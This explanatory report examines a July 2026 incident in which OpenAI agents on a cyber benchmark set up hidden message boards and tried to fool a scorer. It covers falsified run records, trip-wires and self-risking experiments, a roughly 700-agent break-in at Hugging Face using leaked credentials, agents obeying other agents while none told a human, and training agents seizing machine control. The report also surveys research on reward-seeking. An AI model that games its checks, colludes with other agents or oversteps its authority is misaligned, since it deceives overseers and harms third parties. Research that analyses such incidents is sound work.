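# Reward hacking and reciprocal cooperation as explanations of odd behaviour in AI agent swarms

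## What reward hacking and cooperation mean, and why they can look alike

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or fetch web pages. Companies often run many agents at once. Agents that affect one another's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it, form a swarm, and swarms sometimes do things nobody asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

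People have explained this sort of behaviour in two main ways. The first is reward hacking, in which each agent exploits the way its own work is scored. The second is cooperation, either because the agents expect help in return, because training taught them to work as a team, or because copies of one model do not treat their interests as separate. How far these explanations conflict depends on what their terms mean, and several of the terms have technical senses that differ from the everyday ones.

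### How training strengthens behaviour

Developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often several times. A scorer (a program or another model that checks whether an attempt succeeded) helps turn each attempt into a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. The process repeats with another task.

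This loop doesn't measure why the model took a step. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats training as a kind of natural selection, describes the process in terms of "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations inside the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that led to rewarded actions. But a pattern has to appear before training can strengthen it, and the essay suggests that many current models finish training without learning some cheats that would have been rewarded, simply because they never tried them.

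In an evaluation, developers use the agent's score to measure what the model can do, and the score need not feed back into training. An agent that cheats on such a test is acting on dispositions it acquired earlier.

Rewards and scores are both proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something the designers want but cannot measure directly. For a coding agent, the designers want working software, and the reward may be the number of tests passed. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that also satisfies the faulty tests earns more than one that writes only correct code. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that some base policy produces. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model, and the base policy is the ordinary behaviour from which training starts. Training moves the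 model away from that behaviour, so the correlation can break down, just as exam marks stop tracking knowledge when students already have the answers.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave reward hacking its first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and P(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is unhackable if no pair of policies has P(π₂) > P(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁), so that switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They proved that this almost never holds over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random). It requires either that the proxy rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, or that J or P be constant. This is because both averages are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and unless two non-constant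 linear functions point the same way, there is some direction in which one rises while the other falls. The theorem does not establish that training will find such a direction.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward or score in a way that defeats its purpose. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a well-known example in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting checkpoints along the course, and the AI found that it could collect more points by circling the same checkpoints forever than by finishing the race.

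In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) identify reward hacking by coding agents with a criterion that a program can check without considering what the agent was thinking. They score each submission with an ordinary test program that has known loopholes. One loophole lets submitted code shut the test program down with a "success" signal before it records any failure. They then run the same submission through a stricter test program without the loopholes. A submission counts as a confirmed hack if it contains a known trick for exploiting a loophole, passes the ordinary program and fails the strict one. All three conditions are needed because the trick might be in the code but never run, and the strict program might reject a submission for an unrelated reason.

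*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. "Grader" here means a scorer in a broad sense that includes a monitor watching a model in everyday use. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata attached to the request reveals that the grader rewards even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript by hand, so it illustrates the disposition but does not show how common it is.

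Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The boat was reward hacking, but Højmark and colleagues do not count it as reward-seeking, because the game-playing program was not aware that it was being trained. A reward-seeking model may also write honest code if the grader is good, because honest code then scores well. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model produces the same output as a model that cares about the developer's intentions. Their outputs differ only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants, or when the model believes it does.

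### Kinds of cooperation

In biology, *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) follows the evolutionary theorist W. D. Hamilton in classifying social acts by whether the actor and the recipient each gain or lose. It defines cooperation as an act that benefits the recipient and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits, such as an elephant feeding dung beetles with its dung, because selection did not favour producing dung for the beetles' benefit.

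Four kinds of cooperation matter for agents. The first three rows below come from the biology, and collusion needs a third party.

| Kind | The helper | The one helped | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit | Gains | Gains | Not part of the definition |
| Reciprocity | Pays now, gains later | Gains | Not part of the definition |
| Altruism | Loses overall | Gains | Not part of the definition |
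| Collusion | Any of the above | Gains | The people or wider group the agents should serve lose |

Reciprocity is direct when the helper expects a return from the partner it helped, and indirect when a good reputation brings help from others. West and colleagues argue that reciprocity is not altruistic, though many writers call it "reciprocal altruism", because those who refuse to help early get no help later. Both sides benefit over the whole relationship, so reciprocity is a special case of mutual benefit, but it works only under fairly demanding conditions.

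Observers can easily mistake a profitable act for a sacrifice. In an example from West and colleagues, helping costs an individual x and produces a benefit of 3x, which it splits equally with a partner. If only one of them helps, the helper gains 3x/2 − x = x/2, while the idle partner gains 3x/2. Anyone comparing the two would see generosity on one side and free-riding (taking the benefit without contributing) on the other. But whether the act is altruistic depends on how the helper would have done without helping, and here it would have done worse.

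The costs and benefits of cooperation also depend on what is measured. For animals, the measure is offspring. For an agent, it could be its score on the current task or the reward it would get for the same conduct in training, and these can conflict. An agent that drops its own task to help a colleague loses score, but the same conduct may have increased its reward in training if it was trained on a group reward, which depends on how the whole team did. Below, "cost" means a loss in the agent's own score unless the text names another measure.

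Some writers use "altruism" to mean a preference rather than a pattern of consequences. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* applies the word to a willingness to give up payoffs for someone else's benefit. An agent could be altruistic in that sense, expecting nothing back, and still profit from helping, so people can agree on the facts about a swarm and still argue about whether it was "really" altruistic.

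Collusion is the least settled of these terms. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, uses it for agents that coordinate when they should be independent, a definition that fits an exam. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* focuses on markets, where collusion harms the customer, and lists telling collusion apart from legitimate cooperation as an open research priority. The two are hard to distinguish because agents may behave identically toward each other in both cases. For example, sharing a file is good teamwork if the agents are working on a joint project, but it is collusion if the task is meant to test their individual ability.

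### What the agent did, what it was aiming at, what training reinforced

Discussions of odd agent behaviour tend to conflate what the agent did, what it was aiming at, and what its training reinforced. Logs can often show what the agent did. Identifying its aim requires knowing what it would have done in other circumstances, and the relevant training may have happened months earlier.

Biologists similarly distinguish between the mechanism that produces a behaviour and the reason selection favoured it. West and colleagues illustrate this with Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which clear broken eggshells out of their nests. The mechanism is a tendency to remove light, egg-coloured objects with frilly edges. Selection favoured this tendency because it makes the brood harder for predators to find. The two explanations are compatible, and the gull need not know anything about predators.

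Such mechanisms can also misfire. In laboratory games, people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, and punish cheats at their own expense. West and colleagues suggest that this tendency evolved because cooperation usually benefited those who cooperated, and that it persists in artificial settings where cooperation brings no benefit. An AI agent could similarly carry a habit of teamwork from training into a solo test.

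Good performance in training does not reveal a model's aim either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three sorts of motive that could all earn the maximum reward in a simple training set-up: wanting the reward itself, wanting something else in the long run and performing well to keep influence, and a set of narrow drives that together happen to cover every case. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that behaviour that looks the same in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on which motive produced it. "Motive" here is a way to predict what a model will do, and does not imply that the network contains a part corresponding to a wish.

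The three questions have been answered to very different degrees for the July 2026 incident. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the agents' actions in detail. They inferred the agents' aims from what the agents wrote in their reasoning, concluding that agents joined the attack because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help "peers". Their investigation did not cover how training had produced these actions and aims.

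### Handing over an answer key

Suppose two agents, A and B, are taking coding tests in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A finds a file with the expected answers to both tests. B has left a message asking whether anyone knows how to get past the scorer. A sends B the file, and B passes. The logs record all of this, but they are consistent with at least four explanations of A's behaviour.

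A may be trying to raise its own score. If B submits an answer from the file first, A can find out whether the scorer disqualifies such answers without risking disqualification itself.

Agent A may be sending B the answer key as part of a trade. A is stuck on another part of its task, and B might have something useful and be more willing to share it after receiving the key. Other agents may also be reading the messages, and they may be more willing to help an agent that has helped others.

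But A may not expect anything particular in return. If its training included many team tasks with a group reward, many high-reward attempts would have involved passing useful files to teammates, and training would have strengthened that habit. A would then be following the same habit in a test that scores only A.

Alternatively, A may be doing as it was told, because B's message reads like an assignment and A has learned to carry out assignments from other agents. Anderson describes subagent training, in which developers teach a model to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in its agents' deference to one another. In that case, A would have deleted the file just as readily if B had asked it to.

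A's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, might help to distinguish between these four explanations. But it might contain only a remark that B needs the file, which is consistent with all four. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them.

The four accounts do not all explain the same thing. The first two describe A's aim. The habit of teamwork describes A's training and leaves its aim mostly unspecified, and obedience concerns both training and aim. More than one account can therefore be true at once. Training on team tasks could produce an agent that deliberately trades favours, and a reward-seeking agent might share files because it believes that graders like teamwork.

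The labels "reward hacking" and "cooperation" can likewise both apply to the same behaviour. B's pass is no evidence that B can write code, so the score has been hacked. If A also uses the file, both agents benefit. Their behaviour is then also collusion, because the people running the test wanted two independent results and got neither. Agents can cooperate to hack a score, and Hu and colleagues found in experiments that hacks spread between coding agents that share code, plans or memory.

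The same point came up in the debate after the July incident. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that agents began to think of themselves as members of a collective. A commenter replied that the agents were more likely just trading favours. The essay's author answered that collective identity and trading favours are competing explanations but could both be true. The author had already described the collective-identity idea as complementary to reward hacking.

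The overlap ends when an agent has to give up its own pass to help another. If A could send the file only by wrecking its own test, anyone explaining its behaviour by its score would have to show what A stood to gain. One possible answer is that A may have believed it had already failed. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* raises this objection to treating the July events as only reward hacking. It argues that a hack has failed if it leaves the hacker with no reward, and that some of the agents in July knowingly took that risk.

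## What the OpenAI agents did in July 2026

Most of what the public knows about the July incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote one after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published the other, a technical report on the break-in, the company's response and parts of the models' training. The two reports largely agree about events but differ about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

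### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a target program and names one vulnerability in it. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data hidden in the target, and submit it as proof. The instructions told agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

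OpenAI began launching large ExploitGym experiments on 7 July, with at least tens of thousands of agents. Their budgets (how much work an agent could do before it had to submit) varied, and many agents ran for several days. About 95% of those in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had trained it for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do.

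The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software packages from one shared store, where an agent could see traces of what other agents had fetched.

Many of the tasks were also impossible, which the benchmark's creators had not intended. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named vulnerability. OpenAI instead counted the tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer, and found 198 of 898, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because models passed some impossible tasks by other routes, or because the creators' estimate is too high. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to take part in the discussion. The swarm therefore consisted largely of agents that could not do their tasks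 honestly and had time to keep trying, rather than a random sample of the agents that OpenAI launched.

These agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours of starting their main message board, the agents had a cheat that let them work out the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scoring model would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

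The agents called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its own flag through the shortcut. They expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance in the record and reject whatever the agent did afterwards. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

Much of the research that followed was therefore an attempt to get past a check that did not exist. This makes it harder to judge how much an agent gave up for others. A poisoned agent thought it had little left to lose, but it could have passed at any moment by submitting the flag it had already seen. To understand an agent's choices, we should look at what it believed it was giving up.

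### From a request for help to an organised swarm

OpenAI traced the first post on its agents' improvised message boards to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the store down. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which wiped the old messages, and restarted its cyber tests the next day.

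Agents had begun a new board by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. At about 23:00 another agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, started a separate board without knowing about the earlier one. It had concluded that the flaw in its task could not reveal the flag, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July the board's roughly 1,200 users had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

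Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages with simple text patterns. Roughly 37,000 fell under information and ideas, 19,000 under questions and requests, 6,700 under results and 3,800 under coordination. The information category includes replies, thanks and status updates, so its size is not a measure of how much unprompted help the agents gave.

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, which became the board's main coordinator, although no human had put it in charge. It directed other agents towards three ways of fooling the scorer they imagined: swapping the target program for an easier one, falsifying the record of a run, and interfering with the scoring process. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while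 it was active. The recipients often handed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

The coordinator also appointed long-running agents as recruiters. Their job was to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments, sometimes under considerable pressure.

Agents developed rules for working together, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP and naming "owners" for shared resources. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agents did not always coordinate this well. One announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

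On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had given an order. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

Working together this way, the agents produced some results that a single agent probably could not have, including evidence about what the scorer did after an agent submitted. But they failed at their main purpose, which was to find a general way past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had seen none emerge by 13 July.

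The agents made more progress on falsifying records. At least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own run, and about 7% of the records contain false entries that agents had planted. The false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and only very rarely about deceiving people.

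### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the research into the scorer. On 9 July the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing records of another AI model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether any agent had login credentials for the site. On the morning of 10 July an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

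Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. At about 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. It became one of the attack's coordinators, and the agents divided the work into what they called "lanes". OpenAI found that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

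About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

The agents mostly came from one model, faced similar obstacles and shared a false belief about the scorer, so hundreds of them could each have decided that Hugging Face was worth searching even if none cared about the others. This is a simpler possible explanation for such high participation than group loyalty.

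At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer, and activity was already falling when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

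Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert about other unusual activity. It announced the connection on 21 July.

### The behaviour that needs explaining

Reward hacking would account for much of this record, but several observations are harder to fit.

When one agent found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and then "We've found other agents!" This excitement is easy to overinterpret, because the agents wrote in the same style about technical breakthroughs. Some also went straight to the board's practical use, with one noting that the other agents might already have solved the problem it was stuck on.

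In most cases, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents posted discoveries and tools freely with no clear benefit to themselves. Some made a point of passing on what they knew as their runs were ending. The clearest examples are the "trip-wires", small programs that an agent left behind when it submitted its answer, to send information about the scorer to the board. The agent's run ended on submission, so it could never use the information, and a faulty trip-wire might interrupt the scoring and make the agent fail. An agent in the middle of its run might share a discovery in the hope that the board would be useful to it later, but that motive is much less plausible for an agent about to shut down.

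Wijk and colleagues call it a "self-risking experiment" when an agent risked failing its own task to gain information for the others. For example, some agents tried to bring down their own target program to see whether the easier version would load in its place. If it did not, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. On 9 July one agent agreed, at another's urging, to try to force a reset of its own sandbox. It never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test. That evening seven agents stopped running within a five-minute span, around the time several were testing a way to alter their records. The investigators suspect that the tests caused this but could not confirm it.

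Some agents had less to lose from these experiments than others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers believed they were already poisoned. Not every agent accepted the risk. The agent that first proposed the trip-wires set one up for its own submission, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the danger to its own task was too great.

Free-riding seems to have been rare. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the research that everyone needed, or trying to get agents with different tasks to work on their problems. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own task, and a small fraction stuck to that task throughout. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account of the investigation, Cotra writes that she had not expected the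 agents to be so willing to help.

However, the evidence on free-riding is weaker than the evidence on helping. The investigators searched all of the roughly 1,300 agent records for twelve kinds of behaviour, which included helping peers but not free-riding. Free-riding is also harder to see, because an agent that reads the board and contributes little leaves few traces.

Explicit trades, in which one agent offered help on condition that it got help back, were a very small share of the activity on the board. Most exchanges were a request and an answer, with no stated conditions.

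No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A search for this behaviour found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

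The agents' silence towards humans about the cheating fits several explanations, since reporting it would have hurt an agent's own chances as well as everyone else's. Some agents raised the alarm with the board instead, which is more telling. After finding a private key exposed in some logs, one agent called on the others to contain the problem urgently, treating the swarm as the responsible authority.

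### The reasons agents gave for joining the attack

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and tag every motive they detected in each agent's reasoning.

| Motive detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
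| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Direct assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The tags overlap heavily. They total 367, an average of between three and four per agent. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags. At least 18 of the 21 agents tagged for helping peers must also have been tagged for wanting information about the scorer, so hardly any agent in this sample can have joined only to help others. The AI analysis also assigned each agent one primary motive, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%.

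Some motives in the table fit both reward hacking and cooperation, so the counts cannot be read as 97 for the first and 21 for the second. An agent might want information about the scorer to pass its own task, to give it to the board, or both. The bottom row combines helping with reciprocity, so it does not show which agents expected something in return. The sample is limited to agents that joined the attack when it was already under way. It contains no count of motives for the self-risking experiments, where an agent's own interests differed most clearly from those of the group.

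The two reports disagree about the second row. OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Cotra writes that she had expected to find a theft of answer keys but changed her mind when she learned that the agents could already produce the flag for any task. That is a good reason to doubt that the agents mainly wanted flags. But they also believed that they needed a convincing route to the flag, and a record of someone else's successful attack might have given them one. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Under both explanations the agents were trying to defeat the test, and neither explanation settles whether each agent did so for itself or for the group.

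### How far the evidence can be trusted

The record of who posted what is fairly complete. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that their records cover the agents behind well over 95% of the main board's activity and capture a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The gaps come partly from sandbox resets and records that break off early. The missing endings matter because the investigators did not establish which cheats agents used in their final submissions.

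The interpretation of those records is less reliable. Many of them contain millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. These AI analysts made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

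The investigators warn that such a bias could make the agents' motives look better, and their coordination more impressive, than they were. This warning applies directly to the evidence for altruism, because much of it consists of anecdotes that AI analysts selected and summarised. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

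The motive table needs particular caution because the investigators had no time to inspect its tags in detail. Some other findings are based on small samples. For instance, the conclusion that agents knew they were doing something unintended comes from a check of 10 to 30 records, although the quotations supporting it are explicit.

Many of the published excerpts of the agents' reasoning are paraphrases. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print thirty excerpts in the original wording. The investigators reworded the others and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Only the verbatim excerpts can support an argument that depends on an agent's exact words, such as whether it wrote "I" or "we". Those excerpts were chosen for their importance, so they show that a kind of reasoning occurred but not how often.

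OpenAI also controlled access to the data and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. They also say that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting, but that they stand by their findings.

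The agreed scope excluded the models' training and whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's own account of the training. They also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. For example, they could not tell new agents that no scorer would read their records and then see whether they still took risks for one another.

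## The view that the agents were pursuing a passing score

The simplest explanation of the July swarm is that each agent was trying to pass its own test, and that working with the others was the best way to do it. In that case, the cooperation was a method of reward hacking, and no agent had to care what happened to the others. This explanation works whether the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions or for information about the scorer, since either would have helped them pass.

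### Why pooling the work made sense

Most of the agents on the board had an impossible task and a flag they thought they could not use. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped all of them, while a clever attack on one target program would have helped only the few agents assigned to that program.

Some of the tricks the agents worked on could not help the poisoned agents. Swapping the target for an easier program would let an agent stage an attack that looked proper, but a poisoned agent would still have the forbidden flag earlier in its record. Falsifying new entries would not remove it either. Poisoned agents needed a way to alter old entries or interfere with the scoring itself. So both poisoned and unpoisoned agents had reasons to want research into the scorer, whatever they thought of one another.

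A lone agent could not have done much of this research, because submitting ended an agent's run, so it could learn what the scorer did only from another agent's submission. Early on 11 July, agents on the board recruited one called URI23816B to submit with a trip-wire in place. A dozen or more others seem to have offered suggestions, files or patches. The trip-wire sent back the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer, and later agents used that text to aim their own trip-wires more precisely.

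Pooling also spared agents some dangerous experiments. One agent's record ends about 22 seconds after it first falsified a command's output, probably because the attempt crashed something it needed. Another agent published a more advanced method on 11 July with notes on how to avoid disabling one's own run, so agents that read them could use the method without repeating the inventor's mistakes.

An agent usually lost little by sharing. One agent's pass did not prevent another from passing, and an agent that posted a tool could still use it and might get improvements back. On 9 July an agent called GSTX[big] (the investigators substituted "[big]" for part of some agents' names) posted a method for adding false text in front of a command's real output. Several agents reproduced it and some extended it. By the morning of 11 July, others had published methods that hid the real output completely.

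At least one agent hesitated to share a technique when sharing did put its own aims at risk. It considered keeping the technique off the board until it had read the records it was after, in case heavy use led someone to fix the flaw. The board's main coordinator also seems to have treated the Hugging Face attack as a means to an end. It hoped that the company's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, assigned agents to find out, and appeared to lose interest when they found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running.

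### Acting on beliefs about the scorer

The agents' reluctance to rely on the flags they already had is some of the best evidence for this view. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a reward-seeking model that declines to hardcode the answers to its unit tests only because it expects a grader to catch it.

Many of the July agents reasoned in a similar way about their flags, but then spent days looking for a way to get them past the grader they expected. If they had a fixed habit of submitting any correct flag, they would have submitted theirs and passed. An agent that cared about the purpose of the test would have had no reason to forge records. The agents' behaviour makes more sense if they were trying to satisfy a grader and were wrong about what it checked.

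Oddly, the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their chain of thought, even though a scorer that read the full record would have seen both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may come from training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading them. They also note that the agents may have got the idea from the paper describing ExploitGym. If the first suggestion is right, the agents based their idea of the scorer partly on those they had encountered in training.

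### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that the models involved had learned new ways to cheat during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding that copy, used the flaw to reach the original program, and copied the program into its submission. It received a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

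OpenAI then reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training and found that this sort of cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the July models. In the vast majority of cases, the models did something more mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

The agents also learned to probe their surroundings when their tools failed. On 8 May, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It searched for a solution for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package store. Another agent had to make a post on a test social media site show a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, and used them to take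 control of the machine and change the time, which training also rewarded.

OpenAI found that the rate of such probing increased over part of one training run that contributed to the main July model. The behaviour was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. An agent given an impossible ExploitGym task is in much the same position, because the approved method fails and training has sometimes rewarded agents for finding another. OpenAI also reports that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

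This is good evidence that training rewarded the kind of conduct seen in July. It's weaker evidence about how much those rewards contributed, because OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained without them. It also doesn't show whether the model learned a large collection of separate tricks or a general aim of doing whatever scores well. The difference matters for the July swarm because the agents were dealing with a scorer they had only read about, and they could not have known what to do from a trick learned for one particular scorer.

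### Testing whether a model follows its grader

One way to detect a general aim is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the official summary of the reward-seeking paper introduced earlier, explains this method.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as though the new belief were true. They avoided putting the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how models behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

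A change in behaviour could still be hard to interpret. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader preferred style f and the other authority preferred the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is:

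R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and near zero if it ignores both.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the model trained from it. For the second model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so the first model seems to have learned something broader than that behaviour.

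The researchers then tested four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

Another test measured honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

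| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in the grader's favour | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. It became much more honest when told that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

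These results show that training can produce a model whose behaviour depends heavily on what it thinks its grader wants. However, they come from a single run of an older model and mostly from short tasks, whereas the July agents worked for days on much more complicated problems. The trend was also weaker and more mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations, one of which involved more realistic agentic work.

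vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, describes an attempt to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues also warn that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up. They had to revise their own documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results.

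### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

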